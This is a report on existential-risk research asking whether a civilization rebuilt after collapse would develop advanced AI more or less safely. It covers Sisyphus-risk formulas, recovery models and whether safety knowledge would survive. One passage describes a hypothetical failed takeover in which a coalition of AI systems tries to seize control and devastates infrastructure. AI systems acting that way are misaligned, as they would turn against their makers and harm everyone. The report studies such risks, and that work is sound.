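# Would a civilization rebuilt after collapse handle advanced AI better or worse?

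## What would it mean to develop advanced AI a second time?

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, including superintelligence, which would far outperform them. Companies are trying to build it, and many researchers think that the attempt carries some risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Other researchers study how nuclear war, pandemics and similar disasters could bring down industrial society without killing everyone. If that happened and the survivors' descendants rebuilt industrial society, they would sooner or later be able to build advanced AI themselves. In this report, "the first run" means the present development of advanced AI, and "the rerun" means its development by a rebuilt society.

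### Who has asked the question

The literature is small and consists mostly of essays and forum posts, most of which reached the subject while addressing a different question. In *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Brian Tomasik asked how disasters short of extinction would affect cooperation between nations, and through it the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board). In *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (GiveWell, 2015), Nick Beckstead asked whether a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people, but not everyone, could permanently change humanity's prospects.

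In *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, Aldred (2022) imagined 100 worlds much like ours where civilization collapses and then regains its technology, and asked in how many of them people would end up with worse, similar or better values than before. In *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, the forum author Arepo asked how likely humanity is to settle other star systems, and so become secure, after one collapse or after many.

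In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill asked how much existential risk is added by the possibility that humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence, then suffers a disaster and has to go through it again. He calls this extra danger Sisyphus risk, after the figure in Greek myth who had to keep rolling the same boulder uphill. Most recently, *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (OscarD, 2026) considered its title question for a world emerging from nuclear war.

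Only MacAskill's question is directly about developing advanced AI a second time. Arepo, for instance, deliberately models AI in little detail. Much of the evidence on whether a second attempt would go better or worse therefore has to come from work on related problems.

### Collapse and recovery

Collapse means a large, lasting loss of the industrial, technical and political capacities that sustain present society, with many survivors. Writers on the subject consider different levels of severity. Aldred defines collapse as the death of 90% of the world's population, which would leave about 800 million people, roughly the population of the mid-eighteenth century. OscarD imagines a nuclear winter that cuts the population to below a billion. MacAskill has considered a far more extreme case, with 99.9% dead and 8 million alive. History is a poor guide at this scale. GiveWell gives estimates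 that the Second World War killed 2–4% of humanity and the Black Death 17–45%.

Deaths are only a rough proxy, though. A second attempt at AI depends more on whether chip factories, power grids, universities and states survive, and these could decay without any single disaster. In one scenario MacAskill sketches, a frightened public bans advanced AI, birth rates keep falling, and after some centuries a much smaller population can no longer sustain semiconductor manufacturing.

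"Recovery" is just as ambiguous. MichaelA (2020), in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, a discussion of a talk by the researcher Karim Jebari, asked whether the word covers a return of present moral norms or only of present GDP. Aldred similarly distinguishes the recovery of science, technology and the economy from the recovery of values and political systems. Developing advanced AI again requires only the technology and an economy able to support it, so a dictatorship that regained both could do it.

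### What the survivors might inherit

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Safety knowledge is what people use to do that work and check the results, including papers, training methods, test results, and ways of overseeing a running system. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which practitioners have but have not written down, such as a sense of which training tricks work or what a puzzling test result means.

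Model weights are the numbers that an AI system acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model without retraining it or understanding how it works. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight.

A collapse can destroy either a model's weights or researchers' skills and spare the other. Survivors might have a capable model but nobody who knows how to make it safe, or they might equally have papers on AI safety but no computer that can run a model.

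### Before, during or after advanced AI

The same disaster poses a different problem depending on when it strikes. In OscarD's scenario, it strikes before superintelligence exists. A country that is losing the AI race starts a war out of fear, and the war turns nuclear. Nobody has yet lived through the arrival of advanced AI, so the second attempt replaces what remained of the first. Whether the collapse raises or lowers the total danger from AI therefore depends on whether the second attempt is more or less dangerous than the first would have been. Survivors inherit unfinished safety knowledge, with no proof that it would have worked.

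A collapse in late 2026 would be of this kind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), an analysis of possible AI catastrophes, notes that many proposed scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. It also does not assume that developers will ever reach artificial general intelligence. A collapse now would cut off the first run while developers are still working towards advanced AI, before anyone could know whether their alignment methods would work on it.

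AI could also cause the collapse. MacAskill describes a failed takeover, in which a coalition of AI systems tries to seize control and is stopped by people or aligned AI systems. The conflict devastates the world through nuclear exchanges, cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure or the near-complete destruction of the electrical grid. Survivors would know from experience that advanced AI can turn against its makers and that the safety methods of the day had not prevented it. This may be the least likely of the three timings. The researcher Carl Shulman, in a comment under the GiveWell post, judged that an AI catastrophe is substantially more likely to end humanity than to end technological civilization. On that view, AI systems would probably keep operating after the catastrophe, with no people left to try again.

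MacAskill is mainly concerned that a war or an engineered pandemic could destroy a society after it has built and aligned advanced AI. He thinks it too optimistic to expect an aligned superintelligence to prevent any such disaster, because several rival powers could control such systems and use them to make cheaper weapons as well as better defences. The society would already have come through the danger of developing advanced AI once, so any risk from developing it again would be additional. Its survivors would also have more to salvage than survivors of a collapse that came before AI was aligned, since working safety methods would already have existed.

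### A decade, a century or millennia

After a setback of about ten years, most of the engineers and institutions of the first run would still be there, and the harm would come from longer exposure to risk. Writers on existential risk use "time of perils" for the period in which humanity can destroy itself but has not yet secured itself against doing so. One model in *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* measures progress through this period in years, some of which a disaster can take away. In a toy example, each year carries a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that knocks civilization back to an earlier stage. An economic depression that sets progress back ten years then lowers the chance of getting through the period without such a catastrophe by about 2 percentage points (10 × 0.2%). If the catastrophe would reduce the chance of long-run success by a fifth, the depression reduces the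 expected value of the long-term future by about 0.4% (2% × 20%). The inputs are explicitly rough guesses.

MacAskill uses "catastrophic setback" for any catastrophe that returns civilization to the technological level of at least 100 years earlier. For a collapse today, that would mean the 1920s or earlier. People in the 1920s had electricity, cars and radio but no digital computers, so survivors would have to rebuild the semiconductor industry from nothing. Everyone who had worked on AI the first time might be dead before anybody trained a large model again. The 100 years refers to how much technology is lost, not how long recovery takes, which might be much less than a century if survivors had good libraries or much more if their mines were exhausted.

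A collapse that set civilization back by millennia would return people to a time before industry, and perhaps before farming. *How long until recovery after collapse?*, part of a continuing literature review on societal collapse, divides the path from early human societies to a global civilization into three stages. The first ends when people live for most of the year in one place, in a small village with some huts and a few fields. People might not industrialize again after so deep a setback. Jebari pointed out that many societies arrived at agriculture independently but only one arrived at industrialization, and that this may have been luck. David Manheim, commenting on MichaelA's post, replied that earlier societies mainly lacked the awareness that progress was possible, and that survivors would have it unless virtually all knowledge disappeared.

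Readers of MacAskill's draft essay objected to the hundred-year threshold. One argued that even a ten-year setback could force humanity to repeat a lot of the time of perils, and that disasters of this size are probably more likely. Another pointed out that the threshold can also include setbacks after which alignment would not have to be solved again. Suppose, with invented dates, that developers align a superintelligence in 2040. A disaster in 2200 that set technology back a century, to its 2100 level, would leave alignment solved, while a disaster in 2045 that set it back only ten years could take the solution away. This reader proposed defining a catastrophic setback as one in which a society that had built aligned superintelligence loses every such system.

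For a collapse after aligned AI, that definition seems better than a count of years. It does not help with a collapse in 2026, when there is no aligned superintelligence to lose, so the size of that setback has to be described some other way. The first reader conceded that small setbacks need a closer description in any case. Losing a decade of chip manufacturing while every paper and researcher survives would leave a civilization in a very different position from losing a decade of research.

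### What "better or worse" compares

The main comparison is between the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the first run, assuming no collapse interrupts it, and the probability that it does so in the rerun, assuming civilization recovers far enough to attempt advanced AI again.

Sienicki and Sienicki count three outcomes as existential: extinction, a collapse that permanently removes the capacity for a viable human civilization, and permanent disempowerment. In permanent disempowerment, people live on, possibly in material comfort, but lose any meaningful influence over where civilization goes. A disaster from which humanity can recover does not count, however many people it kills, so the collapse before a second attempt at advanced AI is not itself an existential catastrophe.

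If a collapse "set back the clock", as Beckstead put it in the GiveWell post, and history then repeated essentially unchanged, the two probabilities would be equal. He saw no grounds for confidence that history would repeat this way, since historians and economists do not agree on what caused the progress of the last few centuries. Any difference between the first and second attempts has to come from something the collapse changes: the knowledge and resources that survive, the pace of development, what people remember of the disaster, and who governs them.

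The other comparison is of how good the future would be if people avoid catastrophe. A rebuilt civilization might align its AI successfully and then use it to entrench a narrow set of values. When such an outcome becomes practically impossible to reverse, it is usually called lock-in. The worst cases of lock-in are existential catastrophes by definition, but this second comparison covers the milder ones, in which the future is much less good than it could have been.

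Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates how much the quality of the future can matter, beyond survival itself. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that the future, if it survives, will reach 10% of the value of the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. By the same arithmetic, if a rebuilt civilization had a 90% chance of surviving but could expect only 8% of the best feasible value if it survived, its expected value would be 7.2%. Its prospects would be worse than the first civilization's, even though it had handled the danger from AI better.

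## How much would a second attempt add to the total risk?

MacAskill's model of Sisyphus risk, the danger of having to develop advanced AI again after surviving it once, uses three probabilities:

- p1, the risk of existential catastrophe in the first run
- q, the chance of a catastrophic setback after a first run that succeeded
- p2, the risk of existential catastrophe in the rerun

Humanity could lose its future in the first run, with probability p1. Alternatively, the first run succeeds (probability 1 − p1), a setback follows (q), and the rerun ends in catastrophe (p2). Adding these together gives:

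total risk = p1 + (1 − p1) × q × p2

Everything after the plus sign is Sisyphus risk.

MacAskill's first example uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, in *The Precipice*, that the risk of existential catastrophe this century is about one in six, or 17%. That figure includes AI, which Ord puts at 10%, as well as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. If the rerun is as dangerous as the first run and the chance of a setback is 10%, Sisyphus risk is 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, which raises the total to about 18.4%.

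If the rerun is more dangerous than the first run, it adds much more risk relative to the original. With a first-run AI risk of 5%, a rerun risk of 20% and a 10% chance of a setback, Sisyphus risk is about 2 percentage points (0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.9%), or roughly 40% of the first-run AI risk. MacAskill leans towards thinking the rerun would be riskier, because he thinks present society is on track to handle AI unusually well and a rebuilt one would probably be closer to average.

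Nobody has measured q, and some readers of MacAskill's draft doubted that it would be as high as 10%. One argued that a pandemic after human-level AI would be much less likely to set technology back a century, because robots cannot catch diseases and do not depend on farming, and a handful of AI systems could preserve the practical skills of nearly every trade. Another expected independent settlements in space to protect civilization as a whole, though others replied that these might take a long time to build even with advanced AI. Sisyphus risk is proportional to q, so if q is 5% instead of 10%, the figures above are halved.

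The formula also assumes that civilization always recovers. If r is the chance of recovery, a setback leads to the loss of the future with probability (1 − r) + r × p2. If r is 95%, the added risk in the 17% example rises from about 1.4 to about 1.8 percentage points.

### Repeated setbacks

Nothing guarantees that there would be only one setback. MacAskill also considers a civilization that can suffer them indefinitely, with the same risk p in every run. Let E be the chance that it eventually suffers an existential catastrophe. The present run ends that way with probability p. With probability (1 − p) × q it succeeds but a setback follows, and civilization is back at the start, facing the same eventual risk E. So:

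E = p + (1 − p) × q × E

Moving the E terms to one side and dividing gives:

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

With p at 17% and q at 10%, E is about 18.5%, hardly more than the 18.4% from a single setback, because two setbacks in a row are rare. With q at 50%, E is about 29%. As q approaches 100%, E does too, even if each run is fairly safe, because civilization keeps trying until one run destroys it.

The formula also lets us compare reducing the risk in each run (p) with reducing the chance of a setback (q). A small cut in p lowers E in proportion to 1 − q, while an equal cut in q lowers it in proportion to p(1 − p). Cutting q therefore lowers E more only when p(1 − p) is greater than 1 − q. That requires q to be above 91% if p is 10%, or above 75% if p is 50%. With both at 10%, taking a percentage point off p lowers E about ten times as much as taking one off q, because every run carries the risk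 p, whereas q matters only by causing extra runs.

That comparison assumes that whatever lowers the risk in the first run also lowers it in every later one. Safety research that a collapse would erase lowers only p1. The comparison also changes if the rerun is riskier than the first run. In the example with risks of 5% and 20%, cutting p1 by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.98 points and cutting q by one point lowers it by 0.19. That ratio is about 5 to 1, compared with about 19 to 1 if the risk were 5% in every run. At 5 to 1, preventing setbacks could still be the better use of money if cutting q by a point cost less than a fifth as much as cutting p1 by a point.

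Surviving any one run is also less valuable when the risk is very high. If p is 50% and q is 90%, E is 91%, and a civilization that has just survived a run still has an 82% chance of eventually losing everything. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, across a range of modelling assumptions. The case for reducing the risk is stronger if civilization can reach lasting safety within a run or two.

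### Collapse before advanced AI exists

MacAskill's formula does not cover a collapse that happens before anyone has built advanced AI. The rerun then replaces the first run, so p1 drops out. The future is lost if civilization fails to recover, or if it recovers and the rerun ends in catastrophe:

total risk after collapse = (1 − r) + r × p2

The collapse leaves the odds no worse if this total is no higher than p1. Rearranging gives the highest rerun risk that would satisfy that condition:

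break-even p2 = (p1 − (1 − r)) / r

This calculation is the report's own. If the chance of recovery is 95% and the first attempt would have carried a 10% risk, the second attempt's break-even risk is (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 5.3%. The second attempt would have to be about half as dangerous as the first to make up for the 5% chance of never recovering.

| Chance of recovery (r) | Break-even p2 if p1 is 5% | If p1 is 10% | If p1 is 25% | If p1 is 50% |
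|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.0% | 9.1% | 24.2% | 49.5% |
| 97% | 2.1% | 7.2% | 22.7% | 48.5% |
| 95% | 0% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 47.4% |
| 90% | impossible | 0% | 16.7% | 44.4% |

For people who think the first run is fairly safe, the result depends almost entirely on the chance of recovery. If the chance of failing to recover is greater than p1, the first-run risk, even a perfectly safe rerun could not make up the loss. Someone who puts the first-run risk at 50% would need only a slightly safer rerun to make up the loss.

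MacAskill thinks the chance of regaining today's technology is well over 95%, even if only 8 million people survived. In a draft written in 2019 and 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez put it between 97% and 99.99%. She guessed that survivors who had fallen back to hunting and gathering would need between 100 and 33,000 years to recover, then calculated the chance that a natural disaster would wipe them out in that time, assuming one extinction per 870,000 years. Her range therefore leaves out the possibility that people survive but never industrialize again. Rodriguez has since said that parts of the draft are probably wrong and that she now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely. Her main worry is extreme global warming, which could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

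Recovery could also fail for other reasons. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) lists exhausted fuels and minerals, a climate less stable than that of the last 10,000 years, and the permanent loss of technical and economic information. A longer recovery also gives an asteroid or supervolcano more time to wipe out a population that a modern society could have protected. A 95% chance of recovery is a reasonable figure for illustration, but the evidence does not rule out a much lower one.

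How much a collapse adds to the total risk depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose the first and second attempts at advanced AI each carry a 10% risk, and civilization has a 95% chance of recovering from a collapse. A collapse before advanced AI adds 4.5 points, raising the total risk from 10% to 14.5%. If the same collapse happens after a successful first attempt, in a world that would otherwise have been safe, it adds 14.5 points, about three times as much.

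### If each collapse changes the odds

Arepo's models in *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* are Markov chains, which consist of a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them. The states run from extinction and a bare struggle for survival, through preindustrial and industrial society, to the time of perils, settlements on several planets and settlements around several stars. Arepo treats the last state as permanently safe. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* later widened that state to include a civilization that becomes secure in some other way, which would allow for one protected by aligned superintelligence.

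In the cyclical model, every civilization at a given level of technology has the same prospects, however many came before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each time of perils has a 50% chance of ending in safety, a 10% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of collapse, and that civilization always recovers from collapse. The eventual chance of safety is then 50 / (50 + 10), or 83%, whether this is the first attempt or the twentieth. In a collapse, humanity loses whatever progress it had made through the current time of perils and risks dying out before the next one. MacAskill's formula for repeated setbacks works the same way.

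In the decay model, the chance of success falls with each collapse, mainly because each civilization uses up the most accessible resources. If the chance falls quickly, humanity has only a few realistic attempts. Making each attempt more likely to succeed could then matter more than speeding up recovery, and a nuclear war that destroys reusable materials would be worse than a pandemic that leaves them intact. If the chance falls slowly but each attempt is unlikely to succeed, there could be hundreds of attempts. Small, lasting harms such as accumulating diseases or toxic metals would then add up, even if they lowered the chance of success by only a few tenths of a percentage point each time.

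Arepo (2025) worked through a simpler numerical version in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*. The chance of getting through the time of perils is (1 − the annual risk of collapse) raised to the power of the number of years it lasts. If that period began in 1945 and lasts 120 years, about 40 years remained in 2025. At an annual risk of 0.1%, present civilization has a 96% chance of getting through. A rebuilt civilization would have to survive all 120 years, so its chance would be 89% even if nothing else had become harder.

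Arepo then adds "friction", the factor by which scarcer resources lengthen the time of perils after a collapse. The second civilization's chance of long-run success falls to 84% with friction of 1.4, 62% with friction of 4, and 15% with friction of 16. In the last case, a collapse would destroy about 84% of humanity's chance of long-run success, even assuming full recovery, and would be nearly as bad as extinction. Arepo thinks friction is extremely hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude, so the range from 84% to 15% mostly reflects how little we know about it.

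The formula suits nuclear war better than AI. Every extra decade with nuclear weapons is another decade in which someone could use them, but much of the danger from advanced AI may come from a single transition, however long a society takes to reach it. If so, doubling the wait would not double the AI risk, and people might use the extra time to prepare. Arepo accepts that the argument becomes irrelevant if advanced AI arrives in little more than a decade, kills everyone if it goes wrong, and solves all other problems if it goes well. But all three conditions have to hold, and MacAskill's whole argument depends on doubting the third.

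Arepo also built calculators, described in *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, that let people enter their own estimates. In one example, humanity has a 52% chance of reaching the stars from its present state but only 23% from a preindustrial one, so falling to that state would mean losing 56% of its chance (0.29 / 0.52). Most of the loss comes from the assumption that a future time of perils would be harder than the present one, with only a 28% chance of success. Recovering from preindustrial life accounts for just 5 of the 29 percentage points. In this example p2 therefore matters much more than r, though the post warns against taking the figures seriously.

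*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) independently simulated repeated collapse and recovery over 1,000 years, mainly to study how long civilizations remain detectable from other planets. In the model, technology grows and resources shrink each year until the resources run out or a random disaster strikes. Some technology survives the collapse, activity stops for a few decades, and then part of the original resource stock returns.

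In one of the ten scenarios, society exhausts its resources after about 240 years, lies dormant for 100, and then recovers only a tenth of its original stock, enough for 24 more years. It is active for about 38% of the millennium. The rate of depletion and the share of resources that returned after a collapse consistently had the most influence across the scenarios. But the inputs are assumptions, and civilization always recovers in the model, so the model cannot show how likely a permanent loss would be.

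### Nuclear war, pandemics and other priorities

Researchers who care mainly about the long-term future usually give nuclear war a lower priority than AI because it is unlikely to kill everyone. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war this century at about 0.1%. MacAskill considers what happens if there is also a 5% chance that a nuclear war after the arrival of advanced AI causes a catastrophic setback, and the second attempt carries a 10% existential risk. This would add 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percentage points, raising the existential risk from nuclear war to about 0.6%, six times Ord's estimate.

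The increase for engineered pandemics is larger in percentage points but smaller in proportion, because Ord's figure is already about 3.3%. A 10% chance of a setback from a pandemic, followed by a second attempt with a 10% risk, would add one percentage point. MacAskill expects even the worst engineered pandemics to leave survivors in most cases, because remote islanders, submarine crews and people with rare genetic resistance would be hard to infect. A disease could therefore be much more likely to destroy industrial society than to end the species.

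Climate change may not become more important in the same way. One reader of the draft argued that a world with superintelligence would almost certainly have solved it, so any collapse caused by climate change would come before advanced AI and would not lead to an additional run. Such a collapse could still be very harmful, but how harmful would depend on the break-even calculation above.

MacAskill is more tentative about two other conclusions. If serious dangers remain after the first run, donors have more reason to save some of their money for that period. He also sees a modest argument for having one broadly trusted coalition control the leading AI system, because fewer independent powers could then start a global war. Readers raised problems with both ideas. Aligned superintelligence might make the world so rich that today's savings would make little difference, and a collapse might wipe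 them out anyway. One coalition's attempt to take permanent control could provoke its nuclear-armed rivals into attacking first, causing the setback it was meant to prevent.

Preparing for a collapse might be cost-effective enough to compete with work on AI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues built two probabilistic models comparing AI safety work with preparations for a global loss of electricity and industry, such as backup radio networks and ways to grow food without modern machinery. One model, based partly on a poll at an Effective Altruism conference, gave about 88% confidence that the preparations would remain more cost-effective than AI safety work after $30 million of spending. The other, with inputs from one author, gave about 50%.

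*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* reached a similar result for foods that need little sunlight, with about 84% confidence that it holds for the 100 millionth dollar. These percentages depend heavily on opinion, and Denkenberger works at ALLFED, an organization that promotes such preparations. There is better support for the point that this work has received very little money, so its first few projects may be unusually good value.

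### Would a safer rerun make collapse acceptable?

If a rebuilt civilization would handle AI much better than ours, the formula for a collapse before advanced AI seems to imply that collapse could improve humanity's long-term prospects. *Collapse Might Not Be Desirable*, a partly satirical forum post, argues against acting on this idea. Its author set out the reasoning behind the idea in the comments. If existential risk this century is greater than the chance of failing to recover from a collapse, and a future society is more likely than not to be better organized for dealing with such risks, then collapse "seems desirable" for someone who cares mainly about the long-term future.

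Those conditions are too weak. Suppose the risk without a collapse is 10%, the chance of failing to recover is 5%, and the rebuilt society is certain to be better organized, which cuts its risk to 8%. Both conditions hold, but the total risk after a collapse is 5% + 0.95 × 8%, or 12.6%, which is higher than the original 10%. A collapse lowers the total risk only if the second attempt is safer by enough to offset the chance of never recovering.

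Even a rerun that is probably safe could be too risky. Suppose someone is 90% confident that its risk would be only 2%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a brutal or reckless regime would raise it to 40%. The average is 5.8%, which is above the break-even of 5.3%. Nobody has grounds to be nearly that confident. MacAskill expects the rerun to be riskier than the first run, and *Would democracy and good values recover* concludes that the values and institutions of a rebuilt world are deeply uncertain.

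The formulas also leave out the people who would die in the collapse. One as severe as Aldred imagines would kill 90% of the world's population, or more than 7 billion people. A 10% risk of an AI catastrophe that killed everyone alive today would mean about 800 million expected deaths, roughly a ninth as many. Collapse could be the better outcome only if future generations matter so much that reducing long-term risk by a few percentage points outweighs billions of certain deaths. Even then, a slower and more careful first attempt would be far better if governments could achieve it, since it would reduce the risk without killing anyone or relying on civilization to recover.

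The argument looks strongest to people who think the first run is almost certain to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting advanced AI development, wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that governments should put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and should accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs. He was defending the enforcement of a ban, which is very different from welcoming a collapse. A very high p1 raises the break-even, but people who estimate p1 that high usually do so because they believe alignment is extremely difficult. If they are right, it would probably be extremely difficult for a rebuilt civilization as well, so p2 would be high too.

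Deliberately causing a collapse would add further dangers. The post points out that a disaster meant to spare some people could kill everyone, and that one which did less damage than intended could leave angry or desperate governments racing to build AI weapons. The survivors with the best bunkers might also be the people least fit to govern. A commenter raised the unilateralist's curse, which is that when many people could each take a drastic step alone, the one who does will tend to be whoever most overestimates its benefits. The post's author replied that the curse might not apply if inertia and competition were already leading to something worse. But acting on that reply would require knowing that p2 was below the break-even, and existing estimates of p2 are far too imprecise to show that.

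## Would AI capability survive a collapse better than the knowledge of how to make it safe?

Survivors could inherit five things from AI development before the collapse: model weights, written methods for building models, written safety research, tacit knowledge, and working organizations. The number of copies of each ranges from a great many to none. Each would also be useless without certain other things, such as chips or a model to study.

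### What could be left, and who has it

Copying model weights costs almost nothing, and universities, companies and hobbyists around the world keep copies of the popular open-weight models. The best closed models exist in far fewer places because their developers guard the weights as trade secrets. Both kinds are impractical to preserve on paper because they are so large. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive but would fill about a million 300-page books. Weights therefore last only as long as the digital storage that holds them. Flash drives can start losing data after a few years without power, and hard drives often need specialist repair after decades of disuse.

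Someone who found an intact copy of a model would also need powerful chips and the drivers, compilers and software libraries to run it. Chips decay too, and some high-end systems will not start unless they can reach the manufacturer's licensing server. MacAskill thinks a later civilization would have very little chance of turning an old aligned AI back on without first reinventing much of the semiconductor industry.

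Written methods for building models, including textbooks, papers, lecture notes and source code, have a better chance of surviving. University libraries around the world hold printed textbooks on machine learning, and acid-free paper can last for centuries. Some source code is in the Arctic World Archive, a store of digital records in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, kept in case of a global catastrophe. According to the World Economic Forum's *This secret vault stores humanity’s most valuable knowledge* (2019), the archive holds all the open-source code from GitHub, the main website for sharing software. By 2019 that included the most popular libraries for training neural networks. The code is stored on film that GitHub intends to last 500 to 1,000 years, but decoding it takes a camera and a computer.

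A literate person who knew some mathematics could learn about AI from a textbook, but applying that knowledge would take compute, the calculation used to train and run models. Companies often keep their newest training methods secret, so a collapse could easily erase those methods.

Written safety research is a much smaller body of work than capability research, and most of it exists only in digital form. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how machine-learning researchers have largely abandoned journals for preprint servers, where they post papers without waiting for peer review. Safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon are often reluctant to spend time on papers. Many also feel they have to join an AI company to study the best models, and some of what they learn there probably never leaves the company's internal documents. Even a complete set of papers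 would be of limited use without an AI system to apply them to, since a test for deception, for example, can't be run without a model.

Tacit knowledge survives only in people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people know how to train neural networks and 2,000 have worked seriously on alignment. A collapse that killed 99% of each group would leave 10,000 AI engineers and 20 alignment researchers, scattered and busy finding food. MacAskill contrasts alignment with skills such as small-scale farming, which are so common that some people would almost certainly survive to teach them. But the difference in numbers between AI engineers and alignment researchers matters only if recovery is quick, because if it took 60 years to make advanced chips again, nearly everyone in both groups would be dead.

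Organizations are the most fragile layer. A chip manufacturer, an AI laboratory or a team of outside evaluators exists only while it has staff, money and suppliers, so survivors would have to found new ones and write new laws to govern them. Profit would give people a strong reason to found chip makers and AI companies, but a weaker reason to pay for safety work, except where unsafe products lost customers.

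### Losing one kind of knowledge and keeping the other

MacAskill describes two extremes. In the optimistic one, survivors still know fairly completely how to align advanced AI, and perhaps have copies of aligned systems. In the pessimistic one, they lose the weights, the code and the expertise, and face much the same alignment problem on a poorer planet. He expects something close to the pessimistic extreme unless people deliberately prevent it.

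The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, suggested instead comparing how much AI knowledge a collapse destroys with how much alignment knowledge it destroys. On this view, losing all knowledge of alignment while keeping all knowledge of how to build highly effective AI would be worse than MacAskill's pessimistic extreme. MacAskill replied that keeping alignment knowledge is still the optimistic case, because people could use it later.

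To see why the difference matters, suppose a rebuilt society with working computers would need 40 years to develop advanced AI from scratch and 50 years to learn how to align it, and that inheriting either kind of knowledge would halve the corresponding time. These numbers are invented.

| What survives | Years to advanced AI | Years to alignment | Alignment arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 50 | 10 years late |
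| Both | 20 | 25 | 5 years late |
| Only methods for building AI | 20 | 50 | 30 years late |
| Only safety knowledge | 40 | 25 | 15 years early |

In this example, survivors would be better off inheriting nothing than only the methods for building AI. MacAskill is also right that safety knowledge helps whatever else survives. If the methods survive too, it cuts the delay from 30 years to 5, and if they do not, it turns a 10-year delay into a 15-year lead.

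Survivors could read printed records without any equipment, but these would preserve the methods for building AI better than the methods for making it safe, because many more libraries hold textbooks on machine learning than anything on alignment. Surviving model weights would do little to correct this. An open-weight model keeps the effects of whatever safety training its developers gave it, but anyone with the weights can remove most of these effects with a little further training. The model also contains no usable account of how its developers made it safe.

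The severity of the collapse matters as well. Survivors would still have both kinds of knowledge after a ten-year setback, and neither after a collapse that destroyed nearly every library. The difference in how well the two survive would probably be greatest in between, if the world's digital records were gone but a few university towns still had their books.

### Could inherited AI methods help with safety?

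Cotton-Barratt then questioned his own worst case. He wrote that keeping the knowledge of how to build AI might be better after all, because it would make useful alignment work easier during the rerun. He thought this might even matter more than keeping explicit alignment knowledge, if compute was the bottleneck.

The AI company Anthropic has argued that people cannot acquire safety knowledge separately from AI capability, as the table above assumes they can. Aaron Scher summarizes its position as follows: many safety problems appear only in powerful systems, many safety methods need large models to work, and researchers have to see how both the problems and the fixes change as models grow. A society that had safety papers but no capable models could check very few of the claims in them.

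Cotton-Barratt's proviso about compute makes the suggestion plausible. If chips are scarce, nobody can build a dangerous model however good the textbooks are, but people who know efficient methods can get a fairly capable model out of the few chips they have. Alignment researchers would then have a realistic system to study years before anyone had enough chips to build a dangerous one. But if chips are already cheap and plentiful when somebody rediscovers the old methods, companies could build a dangerous system almost at once.

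After a setback of a century or more, compute would probably be the bottleneck. Our civilization made computer chips for decades before anyone knew how to use them to train large neural networks. If textbooks survived, engineers in a rebuilt civilization would know what they wanted the chips for before they could make them. This might also bring dangerous AI sooner, which could cancel any benefit.

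Inherited methods would give safety researchers earlier practice, but on small models that might not yet have the worst problems. If problems and fixes change with scale, as Anthropic argues, that experience would only partly carry over to large models.

### Could survivors recover the old safety research?

Several readers of MacAskill's draft thought he had underestimated how much would survive. One pointed out that the data can outlast any single device, because copying a few gigabytes of papers to a new one costs almost nothing. The last copy would disappear only if a collapse stopped the world from making computers and flash drives for a long time. The reader accepted that a severe enough collapse would do this.

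Safety research would survive only if people kept choosing to copy it. Families would copy photographs, and hospitals would copy medical manuals, but in the first decades, when food was scarce, hardly anyone would have a reason to copy a paper on how to supervise AI systems.

Another reader thought the most important algorithms would fit in a small book, if its readers were willing to do a lot of work to implement them. They also expected recovery from a hundred-year setback to take less than a century, and thought some specialized hard drives could last that long. On this view, deliberate preservation would make little difference.

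A small book might not be enough. A contributor to *leogao's shortform*, an AI researcher's thread of short posts, wrote that machine-learning projects need far more engineering and troubleshooting skill than research ideas, and that it is very hard to convey all the context behind a piece of work. Even if the book explained how a neural network learns, its readers might still face years of failed training runs.

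This would slow both AI development and safety work, but AI development would recover more easily. Engineers can see that a training run has failed because the model performs badly, whereas a model may appear to behave well even when a safety method has failed. People working from a thin book could therefore rediscover how to train models by trial and error, but they could not rely on it as much for safety.

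A third reader, now a visiting scholar at Forethought, expected a rebuilt civilization to invest heavily in recovering the old one's knowledge. Historians would be fascinated by a more advanced society that had collapsed. The work would also be very profitable, since many of today's richest people got rich by anticipating which technologies would become important, and old records would show this in advance. With that much effort, people could plausibly overcome obstacles such as deciphering old hard drives, especially once their own technology was close to producing advanced AI.

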